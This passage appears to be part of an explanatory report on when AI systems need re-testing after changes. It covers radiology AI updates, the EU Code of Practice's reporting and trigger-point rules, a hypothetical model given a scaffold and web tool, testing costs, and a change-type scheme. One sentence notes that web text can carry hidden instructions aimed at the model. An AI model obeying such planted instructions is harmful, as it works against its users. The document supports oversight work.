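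In *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), the College also reports that its members worry about unannounced updates and asks the UK's medicines and devices regulator to review AI tools after every significant change to their models. Such a review would not cover the Aberdeen case, where the model stayed the same. A national commission's proposals of September 2026 may be broader. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), they include continuous monitoring in real use.

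### A small local re-test

In *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*, Carey describes what a hospital can learn from a small test. In 2025, a group led by Syed Muhammad Awais Bukhari ran two versions of an FDA-cleared AI on the same 110 CT scans. The AI measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease, and detects stents. The developer had changed the model itself by adding training data.

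Version 1.4 found eight of the ten known stents, while version 1.3 found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell 36%, from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen cases moved from moderate to minimal, and one moved from severe to minimal. Radiologists preferred the older version's result in 58.2% of the cases.

The test was large enough to show that the scores had shifted, but it doesn't show which version is right. Carey mentions no independent measurement of the calcium, so the older version may have scored too high. With only ten stents, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. These results would still give a hospital good reason to delay the update and question the supplier, which is enough for a first test.

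The College's consultation draft, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, gives a second example. After an update to a program that measures lung nodules, an audit compared both versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The draft doesn't give the number of scans, so these percentages may be imprecise.

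### The EU's duty to update a model report

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models, assumed by the drafters to be about 5 to 15 companies. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks, are acceptable.

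Under Measure 7.6, the company has to update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined", even if the model's weights haven't changed. One example is a material change in what the model can do, through further training, "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computation a model uses while it works). Another is a material change in how the model is used or built into other systems. New evidence that earlier evaluations don't reflect real use also counts.

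The timing is less clear. A company that deliberately changes "a model" must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. If the update is required on other grounds, the company has a reasonable time to complete both after it becomes aware of those grounds. A new scaffold around unchanged weights could fall under either rule. The Code's mention of tools and its instruction to interpret the text by its purpose favour testing before release, but a company that wants to release quickly could argue the opposite.

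The companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and what it can access have not changed. But a company can't know that a model's tendencies are unchanged unless it has tested them recently, so the exception is safe only for companies that monitor well.

Another provision, Measure 7.2, could prevent many arguments about what counts as material. It requires the company to list in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company considers a model safe partly because the model has no internet access, and lists internet access as one of these conditions, then adding a web tool is automatically grounds for updating the report. Evaluators the Code doesn't cover could do the same by listing two or three such conditions next to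 every result they publish.

The Code relies on the model's provider to notice changes by third parties. This chapter covers models, not the systems built on them, so a customer who builds a new agent on the model has no duty under it. The provider must monitor its model after release, for example through user feedback and public forums, and act if a customer's use materially changes the risk. That may work for a popular product, but a provider is unlikely to hear about a private company's new scaffold.

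### Trigger points that laboratories set themselves

The Code also requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each company chooses these points and justifies them in its safety framework. The Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (what the model can reach and use).

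These choices determine which upstream changes a framework can catch. A trigger based on training compute applies only when the company trains a new model or trains an existing one further. Triggers based on affordances or inference compute can also apply when the company adds a tool, or a scaffold that lets the model work for longer. A time-based trigger eventually catches any kind of change, including one nobody noticed. Someone who relies on a company's framework should look for at least one trigger that doesn't require a new model.

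They should also check the framework's date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions that applied in November 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0. Signatories to the Code have to assess their frameworks at least once a year, so a trigger quoted from a 2025 version may no longer apply. They also have to give the AI Office every updated version, with a version number and a list of changes, but the Code doesn't require them to publish these every time.

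A laboratory can avoid some re-tests by testing more broadly at the start. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's requirement that evaluations match the model's expected use, for example by adapting scaffolding, tools and computation. If the original evaluation already included a capable scaffold and web access, a similar product feature may not add anything untested.

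The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Changes that count | Who has to notice | What follows | Changes by third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Those the manufacturer planned, which can include new scanners | AI manufacturer | The tests in the plan, or often a new application if the plan doesn't cover the change | Only if the manufacturer responds to them |
| Royal College guidance | AI updates, system updates, new scanners and image processing | A named person in the department | Closer monitoring and a local audit | Yes |
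| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Material changes, including tools, integrations and inference compute | Model provider | A full risk assessment and an updated report | Yes, if the provider learns of them |

### One model, a new scaffold and a web tool

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory tests a model in March with a simple scaffold and no internet access. In September the weights are unchanged, but the model runs in a new scaffold that lets it work for hours and gives it a tool for searching and reading web pages. A rule that applies only to new models would not cover this change. Under the rules above, whether re-evaluation is required depends on who made the change.

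| Who made the change | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| The laboratory, in its own product | If the change is material, the EU Code requires a new assessment and report, arguably before release |
| A travel company that uses the model through an endpoint | The company has no duty under the Code's safety chapter. The laboratory has one if it learns of the change and the risk has changed materially |
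| The maker of an FDA-authorised device built on the model | The maker follows its change control plan if the plan covers the change. Otherwise it has to apply again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| The supplier of a language-model tool that a UK radiology department uses | The Royal College's guidance doesn't apply, because it leaves out language-model tools |

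The travel company has the least oversight, although its customers face much the same risks as the laboratory's. It should test the assistant anyway. The scaffold alone might need only a bridge study, but the web tool brings in text written by strangers, some of whom may hide instructions in it. The March test had no items for that risk, so the company has to write new ones.

### What it costs to test every change

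If tests were free, the safest policy would be to test every change. As an invented example, suppose a company makes 50 changes a year, and 3 of them invalidate its safety result. A full test costs $20,000 and always detects the problem. Running a control set costs $500, detects 80% of the problems and, counting false alarms, leads to ten full tests a year.

| Policy | Cost per year | Harmful changes missed per year |
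|---|---|---|
| Test nothing | $0 | 3 |
| Control set for every change, full test after an alarm | $225,000 | 0.6 |
| Full test for every change | $1,000,000 | 0 |

The middle policy costs about $94,000 for each harmful change it catches. Full tests cost $775,000 more a year and catch 0.6 more harmful changes, or about $1.3 million for each additional one. That is too much if a missed change causes some needless refusals, but it may be worth paying if a missed change leads to missed cancers or help with a weapon. A company can reasonably use different policies for different harms.

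Hospital staff also have to do much of the monitoring themselves, and the College reports that 37% of UK radiology departments already find AI has increased their workload. The College therefore recommends lighter monitoring for lower-risk uses. A rule that delays every update can also leave a known security flaw open for longer.

The best argument against grading changes by importance is that people do it badly. The brevity instruction in Claude Code's system prompt, for example, looked harmless until Anthropic ran broader tests. The people who decide whether a change is "material" often also want to release it. Anthropic's new policy of running broad tests on every system prompt change is right when the tests are automatic and cheap. Grading makes more sense for tests that need doctors, human raters or months of follow-up.

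### Triggers that don't depend on a forecast

An evaluator can reduce errors of judgement by grading changes by type, which anyone can check, instead of by expected effect. One possible scheme follows.

| Change | First response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that reaches the model, its actions or the scorer, such as a new billing system | Record it | If the record turns out to be wrong |
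| System prompt, chat template, serving software or resource limits | Run the control set | If more outcomes switch than normal |
| Scaffold, scanner software or judge model | Run a bridge study before relying on the new version | If the difference may exceed the margin |
| A tool that can take new actions or bring in outside text | Write new test items and run them with the full test before release | If the new items reveal a risk that the old limits don't cover |
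| Six months without a full test | Compare the current system with the one originally approved | If the difference may exceed the margin |

The last row covers unreported changes and small changes that have added up. The interval in the EU Code is six months, but a system that changes every week may need a shorter one.

Most of these triggers work only if someone hears about the change. A hospital can require its scanner supplier, by contract, to notify both the hospital and the AI's manufacturer before installing new software. The College suggests asking AI suppliers whether they revalidate their products when new scanners or image-processing updates arrive, and a hospital should ask before buying. If a supplier won't promise to give notice, the hospital has to run its control set on a fixed schedule.
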